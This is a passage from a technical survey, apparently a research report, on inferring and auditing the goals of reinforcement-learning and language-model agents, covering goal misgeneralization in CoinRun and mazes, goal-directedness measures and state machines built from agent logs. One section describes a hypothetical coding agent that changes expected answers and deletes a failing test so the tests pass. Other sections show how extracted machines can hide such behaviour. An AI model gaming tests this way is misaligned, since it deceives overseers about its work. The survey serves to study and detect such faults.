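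Observing the agent in more environments can't separate the first explanation from the fourth, because an agent that wants cell 5 and plans well makes the same moves everywhere as one that hates cell 5 and plans perversely. This is a serious problem for Armstrong and Mindermann, who want machines to infer what people want and act on it. A machine that serves the wrong reward could do great harm, and they cite a proof that no policy is safe against this, since for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

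The fourth explanation is less troubling for an auditor who only wants to predict a trained policy, because it predicts the same behaviour as the first. In a network that scores moves and picks one, the two explanations may differ only in whether the researcher reads a high score as good or bad. The auditor has more reason to worry about the agent that wants the coin but fails to notice it, because a little more training could change that agent's behaviour completely. Shah and colleagues' tuning condition for goal misgeneralization addresses this case.

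The other reply is to assume a model of rationality. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, an agent that goes left 75% of the time must value going left by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than going right. This works if its errors are random. But if the agent wants a coin on the left and usually mistakes it for a hazard, it may go right 75% of the time, and we would wrongly conclude from the same calculation that it prefers to avoid the coin. More data of the same kind would make us more confident in that conclusion.

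Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an assumption of this kind is necessary. They call it "normative" because it concerns what counts as acting reasonably and can't be learned from observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. An auditor can also get evidence about planning from sources other than behaviour, for example by testing whether the network's internal activity tracks the coin.

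### Goals that depend on history

The rewards discussed so far depend only on the current situation and what happens next, but other goals depend on what has already happened. A robot that has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order needs to know which room comes next, and it can't work that out from its position alone.

A reward machine represents such a goal as a finite-state machine that reads a label for each place the agent visits, such as "A" or "B", and outputs a reward. Its states, usually called nodes, record progress through the task. For the patrol, a reward machine and a policy's Moore machine can both have four states, but the reward machine outputs rewards while the Moore machine outputs actions.

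*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proves how much of a reward machine can be recovered from a policy. The method needs the policy's action probabilities in each environment state after each sequence of labels, up to some length. If the policy acts differently in the same state after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes of the machine. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine that satisfies these requirements, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards.

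If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes, sequences of length |S|u² are always enough to reveal any disagreement between the true machine and the learned one. When the two machines run side by side, there are at most |S| × u × u combinations of environment state, true node and learned node. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history with the same ending. Any disagreement therefore also appears in a short history. For the patrol, with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps. In practice, sequences of six labels were enough, and the six machines that remained differed only in their node names.

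The learned machine is guaranteed to lead to the same policy as the true one, but the two can represent different goals. In another of their examples, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. Someone who watched the robot only after the task had ended could not tell whether it had succeeded or failed. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit the policy, and a machine with only three nodes fits as well.

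The method also needs someone to label the places in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement by inferring the labels together with the machine. The same bound on length holds, but the number of histories grows exponentially. For the patrol, 414 million pairs of histories up to length nine led to different behaviour, and listing them took almost 25 GB.

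Their solution is to choose which histories to ask about. The program keeps a sample of the candidate machines that still fit and looks for pairs of histories on which the sample is split about evenly. If the policy acts differently after the two histories, a single answer eliminates about half of the sampled candidates. With a sample of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct set of machines by length 13, using about 0.15 GB for the pairs. When the program chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained. Moving the coin to cell 2 is likewise a useful test because the candidate goals disagree about it.

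These results assume a finite environment, exact knowledge of the policy, and an agent that sees the full state and acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. A policy might need memory because the task has stages or because the agent can't see everything it needs. Shehab and colleagues distinguish these two reasons, and their method addresses the first. In a policy extracted from an agent with limited sight, a memory state may record where something is, and a reader could easily mistake it for a stage of the agent's plan.

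### Does a goal predict better than a mechanism?

One can ask whether any goal predicts a policy's behaviour better than a description without goals, instead of asking which goal the policy has. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the answer with Bayes' rule. Langosco and colleagues use the same contrast to define goal misgeneralization.

The test takes place in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The "agent" hypothesis is that the moving object wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path to it, with some error rate. The "device" hypothesis is that each move depends only on what is directly in front of the object and on its last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves give 24 situations, and there are about 10¹⁴ ways to assign a response to each. Apart from some randomness, a device is a Moore machine with four states,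 one for each move.

The probability a hypothesis assigns to a path is an average over all its versions, so a flexible hypothesis gains little from including one version that fits perfectly if most fit poorly. The table gives the negative log of this probability for each path, in nats, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
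| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

If the agent and device hypotheses start out equally probable, the difference of 6.85 nats for the straight path makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. The roundabout route took 66 steps instead of 36, but it still counts as goal-directed because the balloon was hard to reach. Random moves fit both hypotheses badly.

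Whether an object counts as an agent or a device depends on what each hypothesis contains. The object that changed target has an agent score of 30.3 if its goal can switch, but 92.1 if it can't, which would make it count as a device. "Avoid walls" was not on the list of goals, and adding it might have helped the agent hypothesis explain the wall-follower. The agent hypothesis also uses a map of the whole grid, while the device hypothesis uses only one cell, so a device with a wider view might predict the path to the balloon just as well.

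Orseau and colleagues discuss a more general version that considers every computable device, weighted by the length of its program. A device can then imitate any agent by including a planner in its program, which adds a fixed amount to the length. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Weighting by length also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short.

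MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a choice between two hypotheses. For a suspected utility function U, they construct the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. This gives a model of an agent that pursues U at every level of competence. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

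MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π_U(d) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the policy's decisions d, n is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the constructed policies π_U. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the decisions than random guessing does.

In the paper's example, a mouse goes left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. One that always goes towards it gets the maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter. The score is zero for any outcome the agent can't influence, so a robot carried to the hatch by a conveyor belt scores zero for reaching it.

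In a variant of the mouse example, a coin replaces the cheese and the agent always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, MEG can't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", because both score 0.69. If the coin is equally often on each side, "go right" still scores 0.69 and "get the coin" scores 0. But if the coin is always on the left, "get the coin" scores 0.69 again, because MEG scores consistently avoiding an outcome as highly as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that worse-than-random performance could be given a negative sign. The score also depends on the range of test situations. Without the sign correction, only the test with the coin on both sides correctly shows that the agent is going right rather than seeking the coin.

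### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective property, and MEG is one of the main measures they criticize. Some of their counterexamples are technical. In one, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse moving at random is as good at reaching the black hole as one that is trying to. They accept that such cases are fairly easy to repair, and MEG's score of zero seems right here anyway, since the mouse's choices provide no evidence about what it wants.

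Their stronger objections concern what the researcher has to decide before measuring anything. The researcher has to choose how finely to describe the goal, such as whether the mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any cheese. The researcher also has to decide what counts as part of the environment. With two mice in the maze, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs quickly becomes too much to compute, so a practical measure has to leave most of this out.

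They think looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese may represent only "something yellow". They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights couldn't tell which task a network had learned. This only weakly supports such a broad conclusion, because raw weights are a difficult input for any classifier. The result also doesn't count against experiments on a network's activity, such as Mini and colleagues'. Whether probing language-model agents gives similar results is a separate empirical question.

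The best defence of the measures is that they can be useful even though they rest on assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it, and Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. Two auditors who agree on the candidate goals, the alternatives and the test situations will calculate the same score. They can then check the winning goal against new episodes, where it may fail. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

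The sceptics' best argument is that the data never determine what auditors should agree on. Two auditors with different lists of goals can each find one that predicts well, and on Dennett's view both may be right. This matters little when choosing between "get the coin" and "reach cell 5", because someone can move the coin and see what happens. It matters far more for a claim that a policy has no harmful goal, because that claim covers goals nobody listed and situations nobody tested.

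## Can an extracted model expose goal misgeneralization before deployment?

Researchers can't test a policy for every goal it might have, but they can check whether an extracted model would reveal a wrong goal they already know about. Langosco and colleagues trained agents suited to this test. In each experiment, they chose a feature that accompanied the reward during training, then separated the two.

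### Test cases with known faults

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. A program generates a new level each time, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end of the level. In the tests, it was at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

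The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The simpler description "move right" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "go where the coin used to be".

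The coin did have some influence. The agent missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could touch only by accident. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault.

| Task | What went together in training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin and right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the end |
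| Maze with cheese | Cheese and top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow and line-shaped | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | More keys than chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the last task, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

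No published study appears to have extracted a finite machine from any of these agents. One likely reason is that they are feedforward networks, which have no memory from one step to the next, while Koul and colleagues designed their method for recurrent networks. A machine for a feedforward policy would resemble the one for their Amnesia task, in which each observation code leads to the same state whatever came before. What the machine could show would then depend on how the extraction sorts images into codes. If images with the coin on the left and on the right share a code, the machine can't show whether the coin's position matters.

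The closest work on CoinRun is *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022), which trained agents that sort game states into clusters. Training encouraged the states in each cluster to share a most probable action, but in some clusters that action still varied between states. People can inspect the clusters to see which situations the agent treats alike, but the clusters don't form a state machine, and the study didn't use them to test for a goal.

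Langosco and colleagues' results also suggest that grouping states by value can hide a policy's goal. They trained the agent with a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. These estimates would give an Abstract Policy Graph no basis for separating states by the coin's position. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, but the agent ran straight through that wall, so someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have chosen the wrong one.

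### A decision tree with no test for the goal

The most direct evidence that a readable model can expose such a fault comes from a decision tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree to be the policy. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the tree's tests and actions directly, with a neural critic used only during training. The thesis's case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024).

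The task, DistShift, is a small grid in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. Each node of the tree tests whether a particular object occupies a particular square near the agent. The tree solved the training level consistently, but Marton could see from these tests that it had not captured the task. It kept an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava, but nothing in it steered the agent towards the goal.

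Marton then built levels with the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. A tree retrained on random levels did contain tests for the goal, and it solved the levels.

This is good evidence that a readable policy can reveal a fault before anyone runs a test, although DistShift's designers made it to test for misgeneralization, so Marton had reason to look for this fault. It is less clear that the policy had a wrong goal, because an agent that gets stuck may have lost its competence instead. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate the two failures in their own grid world by comparing how well an agent hypothesis and a device hypothesis fitted each policy's path. When a policy went to the goal's old position, the agent hypothesis fitted far better (a score of 14.1 against 30, where lower is better). When a policy got stuck, the device hypothesis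 fitted slightly better (69 against 72). A wall-following tree may well be closer to the policy that got stuck. An auditor would want to know about either fault, but they require different repairs.

The tree is easier evidence than a machine extracted from a log because it specifies an action for every possible input. If no node tests for the goal, moving the goal can't change any action in any level, except by changing something else that the tree does test. A missing branch in an extracted machine has at least three possible explanations:

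- The policy doesn't respond to the feature.
- The feature never varied in the log.
- The extraction merged situations that the policy treats differently.

The second explanation would apply to any state machine built only from CoinRun's training levels. Hudák and colleagues' controllers have the same limitation, because the program fits them to runs sampled from the training problems.

Marton's thesis also shows how much extraction can reduce performance. For comparison, Marton trained ordinary networks and then fitted trees to imitate them. The gap between the trained policy's reward and the final tree's, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 3.4 for imitation trees five levels deep and 2.5 for those eight levels deep. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. The gap was −0.02 for SYMPOL, whose tree needs no conversion. In Lunar Lander, a network averaged 241 points, while the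 trees that imitated it scored −197 and −150.

On DistShift, however, the imitating trees scored as well as the network (0.952 and 0.954 against 0.951), so a tree extracted afterwards might have revealed the fault too. Making a policy readable can also hurt its performance, as in Lunar Lander, where SYMPOL's own tree scored −57. And an auditor who receives a finished neural policy can't ask for a tree instead.

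Extraction after training has exposed at least one previously unknown fault, the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* receive named quantities as inputs, such as the distance between two objects. Removing the distance to the opponent's paddle and retraining the agents corrected the fault, which supports the diagnosis. But the method depended on named inputs, which a network that works directly from pixels doesn't have.

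### How varied do the tests need to be?

An auditor who can't read the policy has to guess which features it might have learned to pursue. Results from other agents are an unreliable guide. The agent trained on yellow lines preferred the right colour to the right shape, whereas Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Cross shapes had the strongest influence on their agents and the colour black had the weakest.

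The experiments used 12 agents trained in one stage and 96 trained in two, and the test objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. Testing one agent on all 276 pairs of objects took 27,600 episodes. The preference scores were right for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, so an auditor probably doesn't have to test every combination. At that rate, though, the scores would be wrong for about 28 of the 276 pairs. They are useful for choosing what to test next, but an auditor should test any pair that could cause serious harm.

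The agents' training history also affected what they pursued. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that had no part in the second goal. An agent trained on diamonds and then on crosses might still favour diamonds, and an auditor who looked only at the final stage wouldn't think to include them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore significantly change the result.

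Brown and Young try to predict such preferences from the training history alone. Their model describes an object by a list φ of its features, each 0 or 1, and uses a matrix S to represent how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. After enough training on a goal g, starting from no preferences, the value of another object is

value(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²,

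where 1/τ is the value of the goal itself. In other words, training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity to it, as the network measures similarity. Suppose the goal is a red cross and S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no confusion between features. A blue cross then has 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring has 1/5.

The model has 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than their alternative models did. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture order effects. All the agents had the same network design and trained in similar mazes, with one run for each training sequence. An auditor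 could use such a model to rank suspected goals before running any tests, but would need data from similar agents to fit it.

### When revealing situations are rare in training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training on a wide range of levels can fail to correct a wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare.

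Scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that are revealing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average, because it does as well as possible in all the other levels. Real training only gets within some margin ε of the best average, so it can stop at a policy with the wrong goal if α is no larger than ε. Suppose one training level in a thousand is revealing and training gets within 1% of the best average. A policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If 90% of levels in deployment are revealing and the policy loses more than half the possible reward in each, it loses more than 0.45 on average.

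One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. In theory, an adversary chooses the levels, and it keeps choosing ones that expose the wrong goal for as long as the policy pursues it. If the agent can see the whole level and training gets within ε of the best possible result against this adversary, the policy is within ε of optimal on any mix of the levels the adversary can choose from.

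They tested this in three grid worlds modelled on the tasks from Langosco and colleagues, where revealing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. Regret-based methods worked with much rarer revealing levels in most cases. The best method, which edits promising levels to produce similar ones and calculates regret exactly, worked at every share above zero.

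Without the exact calculation, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. The agent seldom gets a high score by chance in that world's revealing levels, so the program had little evidence of what the agent could have achieved. When no training levels were revealing, the methods succeeded only if the edits could create revealing ones.

The presence of revealing levels in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned from them, and a high average score adds little. An auditor could use the adversary's method to search for levels where the finished policy has high regret, then extract a state machine from its runs there. This requires only the intended reward and a good estimate of the best achievable score, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the wrong goal. However, the search would miss any preference that doesn't reduce the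 agent's reward.

Moving the goal once isn't enough to expose goal misgeneralization either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some agents on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Several agents succeeded with the cheese in some positions and failed in others.

### Looking inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues found a similar mixture in their maze-solving network, which was trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent.

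Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. If an extracted state machine recorded only whether there is cheese in the maze, the agent would appear to choose between the cheese and the corner at random. If the states also included distance, much of that apparent randomness would turn out to depend on distance. Unexplained randomness in an extracted machine is therefore a reason to look for a feature missing from its states.

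The researchers then tested both goals by changing the network's activity. They subtracted the activity for a maze without cheese from the activity for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often acted as if there were none. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there. Oddly, adding the cheese vector had no effect, and neither did subtracting the corner vector. So the vectors influence which target the agent pursues, but each works in only one direction.

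Examining a network's internals can also help distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. The eleven channels that track the cheese still do so when it is outside its training region. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to a direction of movement. These channels indicated the way to the cheese when it was in its training region, but often indicated the way to the top-right corner when it was elsewhere. A record of the agent's moves could not have shown whether the network detects the cheese in those cases. It apparently does and often heads for the corner anyway, which is hard to explain as a failure to see the cheese.

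Later work found a different arrangement in an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it reached a gem. The same channels, rather than separate ones, responded to all four targets, and the strength of their activity varied with the target. In a maze without locks, where any order was possible, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, although finding the right constant took trial and error. If a recurrent policy worked this way, rounding its memory to a few codes could erase the differences in strength that determine its target.

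### An audit, step by step

These results suggest a procedure for auditing a policy with an extracted machine. The experiments above support its parts, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. CoinRun serves as the example.

The auditor first lists every feature that correlated with reward during training. The best source is the program that generates the levels, and the list should also cover earlier training stages. For CoinRun, the list includes the coin, the end wall and movement to the right.

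Next, the auditor designs levels that vary these features separately and writes down how the agent would behave under each candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues ran tests like the first two in the table, and the third is invented.

| Candidate goal | Coin on a ledge halfway along | Permeable end wall, no coin | Coin and wall at the left, start in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Climbs to the coin | No clear prediction | Goes left |
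| Reach the end wall | Runs past | Stops at the wall | Goes left |
| Move right | Runs past | Goes through | Goes right |

The auditor then runs the policy in these levels and extracts a new machine, along with one from ordinary training levels. The machine can branch on the listed features only if the observation codes or predicates record them. The full table from before minimization is also worth keeping, with its blank cells left blank.

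The auditor looks for missing and unexpected branches in the new machine. If the agent's next state is the same wherever the coin is, a branch that the intended goal requires is missing. If the next state depends on floor colour, the machine has a branch that the goal doesn't require. The auditor can make this search more systematic by comparing groupings based on the intended reward with groupings based on behaviour. An auditor who can run the network on chosen inputs can also search for counterexamples to find places where the machine is wrong.

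Finally, the auditor has to confirm each suspicion by testing the network itself on new levels, because the branch may be an error in the extraction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test. If an agent acts to get some outcome, it should change its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. With a coin directly in front of it, the run-right agent still continues to the end of the level, so it was not running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end once the coin is in front of it. The auditor should also check that the agent can still avoid enemies and cross gaps in the altered levels. With access to the weights, the auditor can check that some part of the network detects the coin. If both hold and the agent still runs past the coin, a wrong goal explains this better than a lack of ability.

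An extracted machine adds little in simple games where the likely cause of failure is obvious. In CoinRun, anyone who thought of moving the coin would see the failure by watching a few runs. A machine is more useful when there are thousands of long runs to compare, or when the policy depends on something that nobody would think to vary. The Pong policy, for example, depended on whether the round was odd or even. Even then, the machine only suggests what might be wrong, and the evidence comes from testing the policy on altered levels.

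### How many episodes does an audit need?

If a revealing situation occurs in 0.1% of episodes, the chance that it never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% in 1,000 independent episodes and about 5% in 3,000.

State merging keeps a rare state separate only if the log contains repeated visits to it. Suppose the agent chooses some action 60 percentage points more often in the rare situation than in a common one that the log contains 1,000 times. The Alergia test with α = 0.05 then needs at least six visits to the rare situation to tell the two apart.

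| Episodes | Chance that the situation never occurs | Chance that it occurs fewer than six times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 7% |

With 3,000 episodes, the log will probably contain the revealing behaviour, but the extracted state machine will probably merge it with other behaviour. An auditor should therefore search the log for rare events as well as read the machine.

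Even after 3,000 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could be close to 0.1%, so the policy could fail about a thousand times over a million episodes. This estimate only holds if the episodes are independent, so 3,000 steps from one long run don't count as 3,000 tests.

None of this helps if the frequency is zero, as it was in CoinRun's training levels. An auditor who designs the levels can set the frequency, but the difficulty is then the number of feature combinations. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen combinations are enough to include all four possible settings of every pair of features. The auditor would run many levels of each. If the agent fails in one of the six, varying its features one at a time should reveal which of them matter. The six combinations could still miss a fault that appears only when three or more features have particular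 settings.

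## What do machines learned from language-model agents show about their goals?

A language-model agent combines a language model with a harness, a program that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results as text. Such agents repair software, use websites and answer customers' questions. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far, or whatever part of it the harness passes on, and writes its next action. This record serves as most of the agent's memory, in place of the memory vector that the recurrent Atari policies carry from step to step. An auditor can often get the record even when the developer keeps the model's weights secret.

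However, the record is mostly free text, and two runs are almost never identical. Before learning a finite machine, a researcher has to assign each step to one of a limited number of categories. The choice of categories largely determines whether the machine can show anything about a goal.

### One state per activity

Cho and colleagues use very simple categories. A fixed rule turns each step into an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent used, and each state of their machine stands for the latest activity. They built machines from twelve public datasets of between 184 and 8,337 runs, covering coding, web browsing, customer service and the use of computers and phones. The machines had 7 to 43 states and matched at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. Because of Gold's result, the researchers claim to recover only the transitions that appear in the log, not the process that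 generates the runs.

Near-perfect replay doesn't show that the categories are good. On one set of coding runs, a machine that recorded only who produced each message also replayed the held-out runs perfectly.

As a predictor, each machine is equivalent to a table of how often one activity follows another. On a set of web tasks, the machine's top prediction for the next activity was correct 81% of the time, compared with 26% for always predicting the most common activity. On the coding runs, the figures were 66% and 49%.

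Cho and colleagues also use the machines to predict which runs will fail. They measure accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their classifier reached 0.94 on customer-service runs for a telecom company and between 0.70 and 0.90 on eight other datasets. Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance. The classifier also used information that the diagram leaves out, such as the length of the agent's messages in each state and how often errors occurred there.

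"Failure" here means failing the benchmark's task, which an agent might do because it lacked the ability or because it was pursuing something else. The machines don't help much to distinguish these causes. In the customer-service data, the machines for successful and failed runs had exactly the same states and transitions, and only the frequencies differed. In the coding data, the machine for successful runs had 9 states and the one for failed runs had 25, but the 16 extra states came from rare variants in the format of tool output, which had more chances to appear because there were five times as many failed runs. Loops are also ambiguous, since failed coding runs contained about twice as many as successful ones, while on the web tasks the successful runs looped more.

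The dataset closest to an auditor's interests contains 1,000 runs that its creators labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier that used only the length of a run and the entropy of its activities scored 0.56. Adding measures of how safe and unsafe runs differ in what follows each activity raised the score to 0.70. The main classifier, which also used message lengths and error rates, reached 0.89. An auditor who already has examples of unsafe runs could use such a classifier to find similar ones, but the similarity doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

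### Two agents with the same machine

Suppose two coding agents are both asked to fix a program that fails its tests. One tries to make the program work, and the other tries only to make the tests pass.

| Activity in the log | Agent that repairs the program | Agent that only makes the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens the faulty function | Opens the failing test |
| Edit | Corrects a calculation | Changes the expected answer |
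| Test | One test still fails | One test still fails |
| Edit | Handles a missing case | Deletes that test |
| Test | All tests pass | All tests pass |
| Submit | Submits the program | Submits the program |

Both agents log the sequence read, edit, test, edit, test, submit. A machine built from many such runs of either agent has a starting state and one state for each of the four activities. After "test", the agent goes to either "edit" or "submit". The machine is the same for both agents, and so is every measure of its fidelity to the log.

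The transition probabilities might differ over a longer log. Changing a test is usually easier than repairing a program, so the agent that repairs programs might return from "test" to "edit" 60% of the time, and the agent that changes tests only 20%. The repairing agent would then run the tests 2.5 times per task on average, and the other agent 1.25 times. An auditor could notice the difference, but an honest agent would also return to "edit" less often if it were more skilful or had easier bugs to fix.

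Splitting "edit" into "edit program" and "edit test" would separate the two agents, but the auditor has to suspect the difference first, as with missing predicates. Tool names are especially uninformative when an agent does most of its work through a command line. One of Cho and colleagues' coding datasets uses the same activity label for every such command, whether it lists files or deletes them.

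The program also deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state. This simplifies the diagram and barely reduces fitness. But if an agent went straight from reading a file to deleting a database only once, the arrow between the two would disappear.

### The tools or the model?

The customer-service datasets contain runs from four language models doing the same tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

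The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made in the runs used to build it. It would replay those runs almost perfectly even if the models behaved quite differently. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. On average, such machines matched 96% of steps for the airline tasks, 97% for retail and 99% for telecom, which supports the researchers' view. But some of this agreement comes from the harness. In the airline tasks, for example, the customer always has to reply after the agent sends a message, whichever model writes it.

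Other studies find clear differences between models by measuring how often agents take particular steps, as well as whether they take them. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and could attribute an unseen run to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. For Claude 4, 60% of all transitions were from reading one file to reading another. Only one model ran in two harnesses, and its habits differed between them about as much as models of the same family typically differ from each other (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.53 against 0.52, where 0 means identical).

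*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness fixed and identified which of 24 models a coding agent was using from details of its runs, such as the order of actions and the resulting changes to the code. Accuracy was 91–99%, depending on the harness. Runs by different models evidently differ in many ways that a machine with one state per tool does not record.

A recognizable habit such as reading many files doesn't reveal an agent's goal, because it is compatible with almost any aim. Wang and colleagues designed one task that comes closer to distinguishing goals, because its tests conflict with its specification. They used it only to tell models apart, but an agent that aims to do what the specification asks should act differently on this task from one that aims to make the tests pass, just as moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "run right".

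An auditor with access to a model's probabilities can also learn about behavior that isn't in the model's own log. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, gave 100 models the same recorded histories of household tasks in a text-based game and measured how probable each model found the recorded next actions. Models with similar patterns of probabilities also tended to act alike when run, even compared with models that had similar success rates. An auditor could use the same method to test a model on histories it had never produced, including rare or dangerous ones. The results would apply only to single steps, and the auditor would still have to choose the histories.

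### When a language model names the states

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the categories. Their agent looks for security weaknesses, and they ran it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable practice computers. The language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses, merges those with similar meanings, and assigns one action category and one response category to every step. The Alergia algorithm learns a Markov chain for each computer from the resulting sequences. Because Alergia compares what follows each step, these chains can retain some of the history that Cho and colleagues' machines lose.

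The researchers tested whether the chains contained useful knowledge by using them to help two smaller language models with the same 12 computers. Each cell gives the number of successes in 60 runs.

| Help derived from the chain | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
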